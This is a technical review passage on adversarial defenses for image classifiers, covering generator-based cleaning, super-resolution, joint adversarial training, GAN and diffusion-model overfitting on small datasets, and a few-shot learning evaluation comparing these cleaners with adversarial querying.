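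BPDA assumes that the cleaned image is close to the incoming one, which isn't true when the generator is poor. *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond* (Chen, Xie and Zhu, 2020) therefore introduces an attack without this assumption. The attacker lets the defender's search finish, goes back five steps, reruns them, and computes the gradient through only those five steps.

One test of Defense-GAN used the task of telling handwritten 3s from 5s and measured how large a change each attack needed. The generators had latent codes of different lengths, and a shorter code makes a generator less able to reproduce varied images. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so the measured changes are twice as large as they would be on a scale from 0 to 1.

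| Length of latent code | Change needed with BPDA | Change needed with the newer attack |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 5.76 |
| 16 | 9.24 | 5.64 |
| 32 | 7.13 | 5.57 |

The generator with the shortest code seems to give the strongest defense against BPDA, but the difference almost disappears under the newer attack. A poor generator can therefore make a defense look more robust just by making the attack less accurate. The same could happen with a generator trained on few images, so a good BPDA score would be weak evidence that such a defense is robust.

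Chen and colleagues also found "holes" in the latent space, codes that produce images unlike the training data or even images of classes that weren't in it. An attacker can use these holes, which are hard for the defender to detect.

### How representation error makes the classifier's task harder

A poor generator also makes the defense harder to secure, as the 2η + ε bound shows. To derive it, suppose that a clean image x and an attacked image x′ are at most ε apart, and that each lies within η of its projection, p or p′. The straight line from p to p′ can't be longer than the route through x and x′, so

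$$\|p - p'\| \le \|p - x\| + \|x - x'\| + \|x' - p'\| \le \eta + \varepsilon + \eta = 2\eta + \varepsilon$$

Jalal and colleagues use this bound to decide how far apart two generated images may be in their attack. With a budget of ε = 1.5, the two projections can be up to 2.5 apart if the generator is good (η = 0.5) and up to 7.5 apart if it is poor (η = 3). To be sure of resisting every attack, the classifier would have to give the same answer across that whole distance, even though the attacker changed the image by only 1.5. Images that far apart may show different digits, which an accurate classifier could not give the same label.

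The digit generator that Bora and colleagues measured falls between these two cases. Its average squared error of 0.005 per pixel corresponds to a distance of about 2.0, which gives a bound of 5.5.

Here η includes error from the search as well as the generator's own limits, since the bound depends only on the distance between each image and its replacement. The calculation also assumes that the attacked image is within η of its replacement, which a defender can enforce by rejecting images with a larger reconstruction error. Without that check, the attacked image may be up to η + ε from the generator's range, and the bound grows to 2η + 2ε, or 4 and 9 in the two examples.

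The bound is a worst case that an attacker may not be able to reach. But even a perfect generator, with η = 0, only lowers the bound to ε. The classifier would still need to withstand changes of size ε within the generator's range, and the attacks on Defense-GAN show that an ordinary classifier often can't.

### What happens to the super-resolution defense

In the abstract of the super-resolution paper, Mustafa and colleagues claim strong protection only in gray-box settings. In the conclusion, they claim that the method works equally well against black-box and white-box attacks, but their own results contradict this. The table shows Inception-v3's accuracy on the competition images. With no attack, its accuracy after cleaning was 90.9%.

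| Attack | Attacker unaware of the defense | Attacker knows the defense |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 87.5% | 60.7% |
| FGSM, 5/255 | 79.9% | 49.5% |
| FGSM, 10/255 | 70.1% | 36.0% |
| I-FGSM, 16/255 | 90.1% | 30.7% |
| MI-FGSM, 16/255 | 89.8% | 30.6% |

MI-FGSM is I-FGSM with momentum. Mustafa and colleagues point out that the informed attacker did better, as expected if the defense doesn't obfuscate gradients. They also note that many-step attacks beat one-step attacks, but they compared them on undefended classifiers, so the result isn't evidence about the defended one.

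They also tried BPDA and EOT, and reported that neither substantially broke the defense. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, combined with EOT, accuracy fell by only 8.9%. But a single FGSM step with a budget of 5/255 reduced accuracy from 90.9% to 49.5%. A many-step attack with a larger budget should do more damage than that, so the PGD attack almost certainly failed to find a useful direction. EOT could add little because the defense makes no random choices to average over. The 30.6% in the table is therefore the better estimate of accuracy under attack, and a stronger attack might lower it further.

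Independent adaptive tests of the complete defense are hard to find. *Investigating Image Applications Based on Spatial-Frequency Transform and Deep Learning Techniques* (2020) comes closest, applying BPDA to a related defense that uses the same wavelet denoising rule. That defense was more robust than pixel deflection under the same limits, but its accuracy still dropped dramatically with enough iterations and a larger budget. The test didn't include a super-resolution network, but such a network is differentiable, so an attacker can follow the gradient through it without an approximation.

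Adding super-resolution to adversarial training has helped only a little. In *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021), a CIFAR-10 classifier had 6.1% accuracy under white-box PGD with a perturbation budget of about 5/255. Adversarial training raised this to 8.2%, and adding super-resolution raised it to 10.4%. Mustafa and colleagues got almost the same result by adding enlarged images to the training data, which raised accuracy from 7.8% with adversarial training alone to 10.2%. Both results are far below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues' network achieved at the larger budget of 8/255. Mustafa and colleagues trained only on one-step FGSM examples, which may explain why adversarial training alone reached only 7.8%.

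### When a secret defense can still help

Not every attacker knows what defense a system uses. Someone might make adversarial images against a public classifier and upload them to many services without studying any of those services. Mustafa and colleagues tested a similar case by making PGD images against one network, cleaning them and giving them to another. Accuracy ranged from 72.8% to 84.7% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. They don't report accuracy without the cleaning, so some of that accuracy may be due to the attacks transferring poorly between networks. Even so, an easy-to-run filter that stops careless attackers can be worth having.

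The protection secrecy gives depends on what the defender can keep secret. Athalye and colleagues argue that a convincing test should at least tell the attacker the network's design and training method, and let the attacker submit images to the system. They accept that some secrets may help. For example, a defense that rebuilds pictures from small patches of clean images may be stronger if the attacker doesn't know exactly how it does so.

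A defender who uses super-resolution has less to keep secret, mainly the fact that they are using it, because anyone can download the same trained network. Keeping a cleaner's parameters secret may not be enough either. According to *Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* (2019), Carlini and Wagner fooled MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and every time on CIFAR-10, using attacks designed to transfer from one network to another.

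### Training the classifier against attacks in the range

If adversarial images exist inside the generator's range, a defender can find them first and train on them. Jalal and colleagues call this approach the robust manifold defense. Their attack searches for two codes, z and z′, that produce similar images but different answers from the classifier:

$$\max_{z, z'} \; L\big(C(G(z)), C(G(z'))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - G(z')\|_2 \le 2\eta + 2\varepsilon$$

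Neither image has to be near a particular training image, so the attack can find weaknesses that ordinary adversarial training would miss. The search is also easier because it is over short codes rather than whole images.

In the MNIST tests, they started with a classifier already trained with Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. They found 50 such pairs, made one small adjustment to the classifier to bring its answers on each pair closer together, and then ran five more passes of ordinary adversarial training. They repeated this cycle about ten times. The table shows accuracy under 40 steps of white-box PGD, with the limit on the perturbation measured in Euclidean distance. TRADES is another form of adversarial training.

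| Training method | Budget 1.5 | Budget 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 89.93% | 76.09% |
| TRADES | 91.88% | 69.59% |
| Robust manifold defense | 96.26% | 95.21% |

The improvement at 1.5 is considerable, but the result at 2.5 may be misleading. When the budget rose from 1.5 to 2.5, the other two classifiers lost about 14 and 22 points, while this one lost only 1. The small drop may reflect real robustness, but it is also one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 40 made almost no difference, which rules out only the simplest explanation, that the attack stopped too early. A different kind of attack would be a better check.

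In these tests, the generator supplied training examples and didn't clean the images that the classifier received, so the result supports using a generator to train a classifier but not to filter its inputs.

The method also needs a good generator. If η is large, the attack can find pairs of images that show different things, and training the classifier to treat them alike can lower its accuracy. With too many generated pairs, the classifier could also overfit to the generator's flaws and end up guessing at random. The generator in these tests was trained on 55,000 digits, far more than a few-shot task provides.

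Jalal and colleagues used a similar method on CelebA to train a classifier to tell men's faces from women's. Before training, the classifier gave different answers for 57% of the valid pairs that the attack found. After 10,000 rounds of training, it still did so for 22%.

### Training the cleaner against attacks on the whole system

A defender can also leave the classifier unchanged and train the cleaner to withstand attacks. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) first found that white-box accuracy fell when they placed existing cleaners in front of adversarially trained classifiers.

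The older cleaners were trained only on attacks that targeted the classifier alone. An attacker who targeted the cleaner as well could make it distort the images further. In one measurement, attacked images were an average distance of 7.51 from the originals, and cleaning increased this to 18.68.

Zhou and colleagues' method, called JATP, trains the cleaner in a loop:

1. Attack the cleaner and classifier together, looking for a change that most disrupts the features inside the classifier.
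2. Clean the attacked image.
3. Adjust the cleaner so that its output is closer to the original image and the classifier gives the right answer.

The classifier's parameters stay fixed during training, except in a variant called JATP′, which updates them too. Its cleaner can then be used with other classifiers. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, for a classifier trained with Mądry and colleagues' method. APE-G, HGD and NRP are older cleaning networks.

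| Cleaner | Accuracy without attack | White-box PGD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.38% | 43.29% |
| APE-G | 82.54% | 27.35% |
| HGD | 82.64% | 7.86% |
| NRP | 82.43% | 13.71% |
| JATP | 83.65% | 41.65% |
| JATP′ | 82.45% | 43.89% |

JATP is far better than the older cleaners but slightly worse than no cleaner. JATP′ is only 0.6 points better than no cleaner, and with two other adversarially trained classifiers it was slightly worse than no cleaner under PGD. Joint training mostly stops the cleaner from doing harm, and nearly all the robustness comes from the classifier. The results don't show how well JATP would protect an ordinary classifier, because every classifier tested was already adversarially trained.

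*Towards Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defenses using Adversarially Trained Autoencoders* reports more encouraging results, with its adversarially trained cleaner withstanding white-box PGD aimed at the whole system. Training a cleaner this way brings back much of the computation that pre-processing was supposed to avoid. The defender may have to do it only once, though, since Zhou and colleagues used one trained cleaner with three classifiers that had played no part in its training.

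## What goes wrong when the generator is trained on few images?

A GAN trained on too few images usually either produces distorted, repetitive pictures or reproduces its training images. In both cases, a projection defense would replace many new photographs with the wrong picture, even without an attack. Super-resolution networks, which learn from small patches, are less affected. Most researchers who studied small training sets measured image quality or copying and never attacked a classifier, so their results are only indirect evidence about robustness.

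### How the discriminator overfits

A GAN's generator learns only from the discriminator's score, without comparing its output with real images. When trained on 70,000 real faces, the discriminator has to find features that real faces share, but with only a few hundred it can memorise those images and reject everything else. A good new face then scores as badly as a poor one, so the generator can't learn from the score which changes would help.

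In the original GAN, the discriminator turns a raw score s into a probability D = σ(s), where σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The strength of the generator's learning signal depends on

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s} \log(1 - \sigma(s)) = -D$$

When the discriminator rates a generated picture as equally likely to be real or fake, D is 0.5. When it rates the picture as almost certainly fake, D may be 0.001, and the generator's training signal is 500 times weaker. StyleGAN2 uses a different formula, −log D, which keeps the signal strong, but a strong signal doesn't help if it pushes the generator in a useless direction.

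Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) observed this in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, where they trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a large face dataset. Training began the same way for every subset, but then the FID, an image-quality score where lower is better, began to rise, and it rose earlier for smaller subsets. Around the same time, the discriminator's scores for real and generated pictures drifted apart. It also began to score real faces from outside the training set more like generated ones, which is strong evidence that it had memorised the training images. By then it was responding to only a few features, so the generator could get everything else wrong without penalty.

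*Deceive D* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in a GAN trained on 7,000 faces. Late in training, the discriminator could classify every picture correctly and with high confidence, while the generated faces got worse.

### Distorted pictures or copied ones

In *When do GANs replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) found that copying depends on both the size and the complexity of the dataset. They also reported that image quality fell and then rose as the dataset grew, possibly because a GAN can copy a tiny set well and learn from a large one, but does neither with a set in between.

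Other experiments on small sets disagree about which failure to expect. *GAN-Leaks* (2019) trained two kinds of GAN on faces 64 pixels wide and tested whether an outsider could identify which faces were in the training set by checking how closely the GAN's output matched them. With up to 512 training faces, the test scored above 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The paper left out two other models because they were too unstable on small sets. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020), however, found that smaller training sets produced samples further from the training data, possibly because the discriminator had memorised the data and gave the generator poor feedback.

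Suppose a GAN copies its training images and can produce only the 25 support images of a 5-way 5-shot task. Defense-GAN then replaces every query image with one of those 25, and the classifier, which has already fitted them, will probably return that image's label. The whole system therefore labels a query image by comparing its pixels with those of the support images, and the visual features that the classifier learned from the base classes hardly matter.

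This wouldn't reliably stop an attack either. Let a be the stored image nearest to the photograph x, and b the nearest one from another class. A change δ makes the defense return b instead of a if

$$2\,\delta \cdot (b - a) > \|x - b\|_2^2 - \|x - a\|_2^2$$

If a and b differ by an average of 0.25 per value on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can raise the left side to about 48. If the squared distances from x to a and b are 200 and 230, the attacker needs only 30, the difference between them.

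A GAN that produces distorted pictures causes a different error. The search returns the distorted picture whose pixels are closest to the input's, and the classifier may not have been trained on anything like it.

Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery*, measured such errors with almost the same search that Defense-GAN uses. They couldn't train a good GAN on very small sets, so for those they used GLO, which has no discriminator. GLO gives each training image a fixed random code and trains the generator to turn the code into that image. The table shows the median squared error of their searches for training faces and for new faces.

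| Training faces | Error on training faces | Error on new faces | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.0010 | 0.0330 | 33 |
| 1,024 | 0.0020 | 0.0081 | 4.1 |
| 8,192 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 1.2 |
| 26,000 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 1.0 |

Training on more images cut the error on new faces to about a seventh. An autoencoder that Webster and colleagues trained with a discriminator also had about ten times more error on new faces than on its 128 training faces. A cleaner such as MagNet, which also uses autoencoders, could therefore work poorly too when data is scarce.

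Memorisation doesn't explain every poor reconstruction, however. A GAN that Webster and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had an error of about 0.23 on both training images and new ones, so it had not memorised its data. The search recovered the GAN's own pictures with an error of only 0.0013, so the error was high because the generator couldn't reproduce real CIFAR-10 pictures well. The same design had an error of about 0.05 on faces.

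### How far augmentation helps

The usual remedy for overfitting is augmentation, or training on altered copies of the images. But a GAN trained on tilted faces learns to generate tilted faces. Karras and colleagues avoided this by applying each kind of change with probability p to every image given to the discriminator, real or generated. If some real faces stay upright, the generator can match the mix of upright and tilted faces only by producing upright faces before the changes are applied. In their tests, this worked as long as p stayed below about 0.8.

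Their method, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), sets p during training. It tracks

$$r = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}(D(x_{\text{train}}))\big]$$

where D is now the raw score, positive for pictures that the discriminator takes to be real. A value of 1 means that every training image gets a positive score, a sign of complete overfitting. ADA raises p when r exceeds 0.6, which corresponds to positive scores for 80% of the training images, and lowers p when r falls below it.

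| Dataset | Training images | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in artworks | 1,336 | 57.3 | 18.2 |
| Breast-cancer tissue | 1,944 crops from 162 images | 97.7 | 15.7 |
| Dogs | about 5,000 | 19.4 | 7.4 |
| Cats | about 5,000 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| CIFAR-10, with class labels | 50,000 | 7.0 | 3.5 |

Without augmentation, StyleGAN2 generally produced poor, repetitive faces when trained on fewer than 30,000 images. With ADA, the results were still reasonable with 5,000 images. On CIFAR-10, ADA and some tuning for that dataset improved the best published FID from 5.59 to 2.42. Karras and colleagues concluded that CIFAR-10 is a limited-data benchmark. By that standard, the GANs were already short of data when Defense-GAN failed its tests on CIFAR-10.

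Jiang and colleagues proposed an alternative that presents some generated pictures to the discriminator as real, which keeps it from becoming overconfident. A more recent benchmark shows that neither method removes the need for data. In *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, De Mitri, Wang and Huber (2025) trained StyleGAN2 on faces and on scenes with six kinds of object, such as beds, cars and trees.

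| Images | Number | FID without ADA | FID with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 119 | 207.9 | 37.7 |
| Faces | 1,127 | 184.0 | 16.7 |
| Faces | 19,451 | 18.4 | 12.2 |
| Scenes | 120 | 274.1 | 234.0 |
| Scenes | 1,200 | 90.6 | 59.8 |
| Scenes | 14,735 | 21.1 | 16.1 |

ADA helped far more with faces, which all have roughly the same layout. With 120 scenes, StyleGAN2 produced little more than coloured patches. Variety had a similar effect with medical images. In *Medical Imaging Complexity and its Effects on GAN Performance* (2024), FID was best for chest X-rays, the most uniform collection, and worst for pictures of polyps, the most varied. Across the paper's datasets, increasing the training set from 500 to 2,500 images lowered StyleGAN3's FID by 48% on average.

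The hardest test in De Mitri and colleagues' benchmark used all 1,000 ImageNet classes with about 13 images each. BigGAN, a GAN that takes the class as an extra input, had an FID of 217.9 (lower is better), and most of its pictures showed no recognisable object of the requested class. Training on ten times as many images lowered the FID only to 154.6. An augmentation method related to ADA improved both scores by about 20 to 25 points, but made BigGAN much worse on the 119 faces.

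These scores may even overstate the quality of generators trained on little data. StyleGAN2 trained with ADA on 1,127 faces had a slightly better FID than StyleGAN2 trained without ADA on 19,451, yet De Mitri and colleagues still saw noticeable distortions. Karras and colleagues calculated that a generator that only copied 1,000 training faces would score as well as theirs did when trained on the same 1,000.

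### What 25 images can span

The problem with very small training sets is easier to see in a linear generator, which builds every picture by adding fixed patterns in different amounts. If it learns those patterns from 25 CIFAR images, the pictures it can produce span at most 25 dimensions, while CIFAR images have 3,072.

How much this matters depends on how the variation in real pictures spreads over the dimensions. Assume that the k-th most important direction holds a share of the variance proportional to 1/k. The best r directions then hold

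$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{r} 1/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{3072} 1/k}$$

of the total. This is 44% for 25 directions and 79% for 500. Assume also that pixel values typically deviate from the average picture by 64 on the 0-to-255 scale. The table shows the typical error that remains on a clean image and how much random noise the projection lets through.

| Directions | Variance kept | Typical error | Random noise kept |
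|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 44% | 48 | 0.8% |
| 500 | 79% | 29 | 16% |
| 2,700 | 98.5% | 8 | 88% |

With 25 directions, cleaning removes almost all the noise but changes the picture by about six times the usual attack budget of 8. Reducing this error to 8 takes so many directions that most of the noise remains. Both assumptions are illustrative. If the variance of real pictures is more concentrated in the leading directions than assumed, 25 directions would keep more than 44% of it.

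The calculation is also optimistic because it uses the best 25 directions, which 25 random images are unlikely to reveal. Klug and Heckel (2022), in *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction*, analysed a linear denoiser for images that vary in d independent ways. They proved that its error, leaving out constants and logarithms, is at most d/N plus a floor set by the noise, where N is the number of training images. A denoiser that always returns a blank image has an error of 1 on this scale. With d = 500, the d/N term is 0.01 for 50,000 training images and 20 for 25, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a denoiser trained on 25 images.

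Unlike the linear generator, which only adds up fixed patterns, a neural network can shift an edge or reuse a texture elsewhere in the picture. It may therefore learn more from 25 images, but it can also memorise them.

### Diffusion models copy small datasets too

Diffusion models have overtaken GANs in much of image generation. A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images, and it generates a new image by starting with pure noise and removing it in many steps. Training has no discriminator, so it can't fail in quite the same way as GAN training, but a small dataset still causes the model to copy its training images.

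The reason lies in the training goal. For training images $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and noise of standard deviation σ, the denoiser with the lowest possible training error turns a noisy picture y into

$$f(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i(y)\, x_i, \qquad w_i(y) \propto e^{-\|y - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. This denoiser can only average its training images, and one of them usually dominates. Suppose σ is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is very heavy noise, and the squared distances from y to its two nearest training images differ by 30. The nearest one then gets $e^{60}$ times as much weight as the other. A perfectly trained diffusion model would therefore replace a new photograph with a stored one, as a copying GAN would.

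Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) provide the closest evidence on cleaning itself in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*. They trained denoisers on between 1 and 100,000 faces and tested them on new ones. With 1 or 10 training faces, the output for a new face was poor no matter how little noise the input contained. Models trained on up to 100 faces generated near-copies of them, and those trained on 1,000 generated distorted versions. With 100,000, the denoisers performed as well on new faces as on training faces. Two models trained on separate sets of that size generated nearly the same pictures from the same starting noise, so they had learned what faces have in common.

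A developer can stop training before the model starts copying its training images. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale images of faces. The models produced good samples after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set, and began copying after about 300 steps per training image. With 5,000 images, a developer could therefore stop between 100,000 and 1.5 million steps. With fewer than about 330, copying starts before the samples are good. With 25 images, copying would start after about 7,500 steps if the same ratio held, although 25 is well below the smallest set they tested. A smaller network wouldn't solve this, because it delays good samples and copying by the same factor.

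Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found a similar pattern with 2,048 to 16,384 colour images from CIFAR-10. Larger training sets delayed and slowed copying, and improved the best image quality the model reached beforehand. FID again failed to reveal copying, since it was nearly the same whether they compared the generated images with the training set or with new images.

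Copying doesn't affect all images equally. According to *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), models trained on limited data often generate both copies and new pictures. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) trained a model on 10,000 faces until 29.2% of its output was copied, and found that common-looking faces were copied first. A cleaner trained on a few thousand images might therefore reconstruct some photographs well but make others look more like a memorized training image, so its average error could hide serious mistakes.

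Changes to training can reduce copying. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) studied models trained on only 300 faces and found that ordinary training produced overconfident guesses from very noisy inputs, where a cautious denoiser would return a blur. Its alternative training method lets the developer trade copying against image quality. When a defense adds heavy noise to hide an attack and then removes the noise, an overconfident guess during removal can decide which object appears.

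### Classes the generator has never seen

A few-shot defender can make copying much less likely by training the generator on the base classes, but the generator may be unable to produce images of the new classes. If the base classes include foxes but not wolves, projection might turn a clean photograph of a wolf into one of a fox, much as Bau and colleagues' bedroom GAN turned a dining table into something like a bed.

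The damage depends on whether the defender also cleans the support images. If the defender cleans only the queries, the classifier has to match a wolf that now looks like a fox to uncleaned pictures of wolves, and it may choose another class. If the defender cleans the support images too, all the wolves may become foxes, but the classifier can still recognise them because it learns what "wolf" means from those images.

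Cleaning both sets fails when the generator turns two new classes into the same familiar one. If wolves and jackals both become indistinguishable foxes, the classifier can only guess between them. Its accuracy on a balanced 5-way task then can't exceed 80%, even if it always gets the other three classes right.

Direct measurements of this effect are hard to find, but results from a related task suggest it is real. FUNIT is a GAN that takes a photograph and a few examples of a new class, and redraws the photograph as a member of that class. De Mitri and colleagues report that it often fails when the new class looks very different from the training classes, and that it works better after training on more classes. Abdollahzadeh and colleagues likewise list incompatible knowledge transfer among the main problems of generation with little data. A wide variety of base classes should therefore help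 a defender, though it can't guarantee that the generator will cover a particular new class.

Unseen classes can't explain the negative result of Goldblum and colleagues, whose cleaners had trained on the new classes too.

### How much data a restoration network needs

Restoration networks need much less data to produce good pictures. Klug and Heckel trained denoisers on 100 to 100,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on classes left out of training. About 100 photographs were enough for a decent denoiser. The curve they fitted to their results implies that it scored only about 0.6 decibels below one trained on 6,000, which means roughly 15% more squared error. Beyond 6,000, extra images helped even less.

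The source of the photographs also mattered little. Klug and Heckel enlarged a training set from 3,000 to 10,000 images in two ways, once with more ImageNet photographs and once with pictures from other collections, including DIV2K. The resulting denoisers differed by only 0.013 decibels.

Super-resolution benefits from more data for longer. In the same study, a tenfold increase in images improved the result by about 0.6 decibels up to roughly 30,000 images, but by only about 0.2 decibels from 60,000 onwards. These counts refer to patches of 128 by 128 pixels, so they aren't directly comparable with DIV2K's 800 large photographs.

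These results seem to conflict with those of Kadkhodaie and colleagues, whose denoisers copied their training images when trained on only 100 faces. The difference between the tasks probably explains this. Klug and Heckel's network removes one moderate level of noise, so most of the picture is still visible and the network can work from nearby pixels. A diffusion model also has to start from pure noise, where it must generate the whole face. A defense that makes only small corrections should therefore need fewer training images than one that regenerates the object.

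Small pictures reduce this advantage. Klug and Heckel trained on patches of 256 by 256 pixels, so 100 patches contain as many pixels as 6,400 CIFAR pictures. The 25 support images of a CIFAR task contain 25,600 pixels, less than 1% of a single DIV2K photograph. Cutting them into overlapping squares of 8 by 8 pixels gives 15,625 examples, but many of these are nearly identical, and all come from the same 25 scenes.

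Good restoration also doesn't guarantee good protection, as the comparison between SESR-M2 and EDSR showed. Klug and Heckel's curves indicate how many training images a network needs to remove random noise or enlarge a clean picture, but a network trained on that many may still let an attack through.

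## What happened when these defenses were tested in few-shot learning?

Both defenses did badly. Goldblum and colleagues added each one to a few-shot classifier that got 82.81% of unattacked images right on its own. With either defense, that fell to 35.15%. Under attack, accuracy was 28.05% with Defense-GAN and 23.00% with super-resolution, on tasks where random guessing gets about 20%. Both defenses had been trained on all of CIFAR-100, including images of the new classes, so a shortage of training images is unlikely to explain the results.

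### How R2-D2 learns new classes

R2-D2, the classifier in this test, adapts to a new task by fitting only its final linear layer, which turns an image's features into a score for each class. It uses ridge regression, an old statistical method with an exact solution. Let X hold the features of the support images, one image per row, and let Y hold their labels, with a 1 in the column of the right class and 0 elsewhere. The best weights W minimise

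$$\|XW - Y\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

where λ penalises large weights, so that the layer doesn't fit the quirks of a few images. *Meta-learning with differentiable closed-form solvers* writes the solution as

$$W = X^{\top}(XX^{\top} + \lambda I)^{-1} Y$$

In the original design, each CIFAR-FS image has 8,064 features. But with 25 support images, the matrix to invert is only 25 by 25, so fitting the layer is fast.

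The solution is a formula, so gradients can pass through it during training. Each meta-training step draws a practice task from the base classes, fits W to the support images, and adjusts the feature extractor to lower the loss on the query images. The extractor gradually learns features that let a layer fitted to a few images work on other images. In the original tests, R2-D2 scored 79.4% on 5-way 5-shot CIFAR-FS tasks.

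This training does not prepare R2-D2 for an attack. Goldblum and colleagues attacked R2-D2 and two other few-shot learners with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, and accuracy fell to 0.00% for all three.

### Adversarial querying

Goldblum and colleagues compared the cleaners with adversarial querying, their own form of adversarial training for few-shot learners. Its goal is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{S,(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(F_{A(\theta,S)},\, x+\delta,\, y\big)\Big]$$

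where S is a practice task's support set, A(θ, S) stands for the classifier's parameters after it has adapted to S, and F is the adapted classifier. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a practice task from the base classes.
2. Fit the classifier to the clean support images.
3. Attack the query images to raise the fitted classifier's loss.
4. Adjust the feature network to lower the loss on the attacked queries.

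The support images stay clean because the aim is to classify attacked queries correctly, and attacking both sets would double the number of attacks to compute. Attacking both had mixed effects on MAML, a learner that adapts its whole network to each task. On 1-shot tasks, robust accuracy rose from 17.9% to 19.1% on Mini-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, but fell from 88.7% to 82.2% on handwritten characters.

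Adversarial querying takes less time than its reputation suggests. On four graphics cards, one pass of R2-D2 training took 0.067 hours without attacks and 0.18 hours with them, or about 4 and 11 hours over all 60 passes.

The attacks have to be part of the training on base classes. When MAML was trained normally on those classes and attacks were added only while it adapted to the support images, its robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks was 1.55%. Adversarial querying therefore needs plenty of data too. *Defensive Few-shot Adversarial Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019) proposes a similar method with the same requirement. Mini-ImageNet reserves 64 of its 100 classes for training, and CIFAR-FS follows the same criteria. At 600 images per class, that would be 38,400 training images.

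### The test and its results

Goldblum and colleagues found Defense-GAN's original generator too weak even for the 32-pixel images of CIFAR-FS, so they replaced it with a Progressive GAN. For the super-resolution defense, they kept the wavelet step and enlarged the images with SRResNet. They trained both networks on all of CIFAR-100 and placed each defense in front of an R2-D2 classifier trained without adversarial images.

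The table shows their results on 5-shot CIFAR-FS under 20-step PGD at 8/255. In the third row, the feature network went through ordinary adversarial training on the base classes, without practice tasks. The last column averages the two accuracies.

| Defense | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.81% | 0.00% | 41.4% |
| Adversarial querying | 69.25% | 44.80% | 57.0% |
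| Ordinary adversarial training | 53.26% | 33.33% | 43.3% |
| Super-resolution | 35.15% | 23.00% | 29.1% |
| Defense-GAN | 35.15% | 28.05% | 31.6% |

The tasks were almost certainly 5-way, since 82.81% is close to the 79.4% that R2-D2 first scored on 5-way tasks and well below the 91.7% it scored on 2-way tasks. Random guessing would then score 20%. Under attack, super-resolution scored 3 points above that and Defense-GAN scored 8 points above it.

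Cleaning the images lowered accuracy far more than the attack then did. Accuracy on unattacked images fell by 47.7 points after cleaning, and the attack lowered it by another 7.1 points with Defense-GAN and 12.2 with super-resolution. These smaller drops are poor evidence of robustness because there was little accuracy left to lose. A cleaner that replaced every image with the same grey square would score 20% with or without an attack, and it would also beat the undefended classifier's 0.00% under attack.

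A conference reviewer of Goldblum and colleagues' paper suggested averaging natural and robust accuracy, since an attacker may leave an image unaltered. By that measure, Defense-GAN and super-resolution are both worse than no defense. Defense-GAN gives more right answers than the undefended classifier only if attackers have altered more than about 63% of the incoming images, and super-resolution only if they have altered more than about 67%. Adversarial querying needs only about 23% to be altered.

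Several reviewers criticised adversarial querying for losing too much natural accuracy. In these tests it lost 13.6 percentage points, less than a third of what either pre-processing defense lost. It was also more accurate under attack than either pre-processing defense was on unattacked images.

Goldblum and colleagues also tried adding blocks inside the classifier that remove noise from the features instead of the image. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet tasks, an R2-D2 classifier trained with adversarial querying scored 31.52% under attack without such a block and 31.14% with one in the best position tested.

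### Two identical scores

The two cleaners have exactly the same natural accuracy, 35.15%, which is odd given how different they are. If each score could fall anywhere within a 10-point range, they would match to two decimal places only about once in a thousand times. The paper also reports 35.15% as the natural accuracy of a different classifier on 1-shot tasks. An earlier version of the table gave the undefended classifier 83.30% instead of 82.81%, but its figures for both cleaners were the same as in the later version. None of the five reviewers mentioned the identical scores.

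A copying error is the most likely explanation, and the super-resolution figure is the more doubtful of the two. Goldblum and colleagues write in their text that Defense-GAN did significantly worse than adversarial querying in both natural and robust accuracy, but they write only that super-resolution "achieves little robustness". A natural accuracy of 35% would also be surprisingly low for a method that preserves most of the picture. In the original tests on photographs, super-resolution lowered natural accuracy by only about 5 points.

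If the natural accuracy given for super-resolution is wrong, the true value could be much higher, and the attack would then have caused more of the loss in accuracy. The robust accuracy of 23.00% would still be very low.

### How strong was the attack?

Goldblum and colleagues don't specify whether they used PGD to attack the cleaner and classifier together or only the classifier. The test would be hard in a different way in each case.

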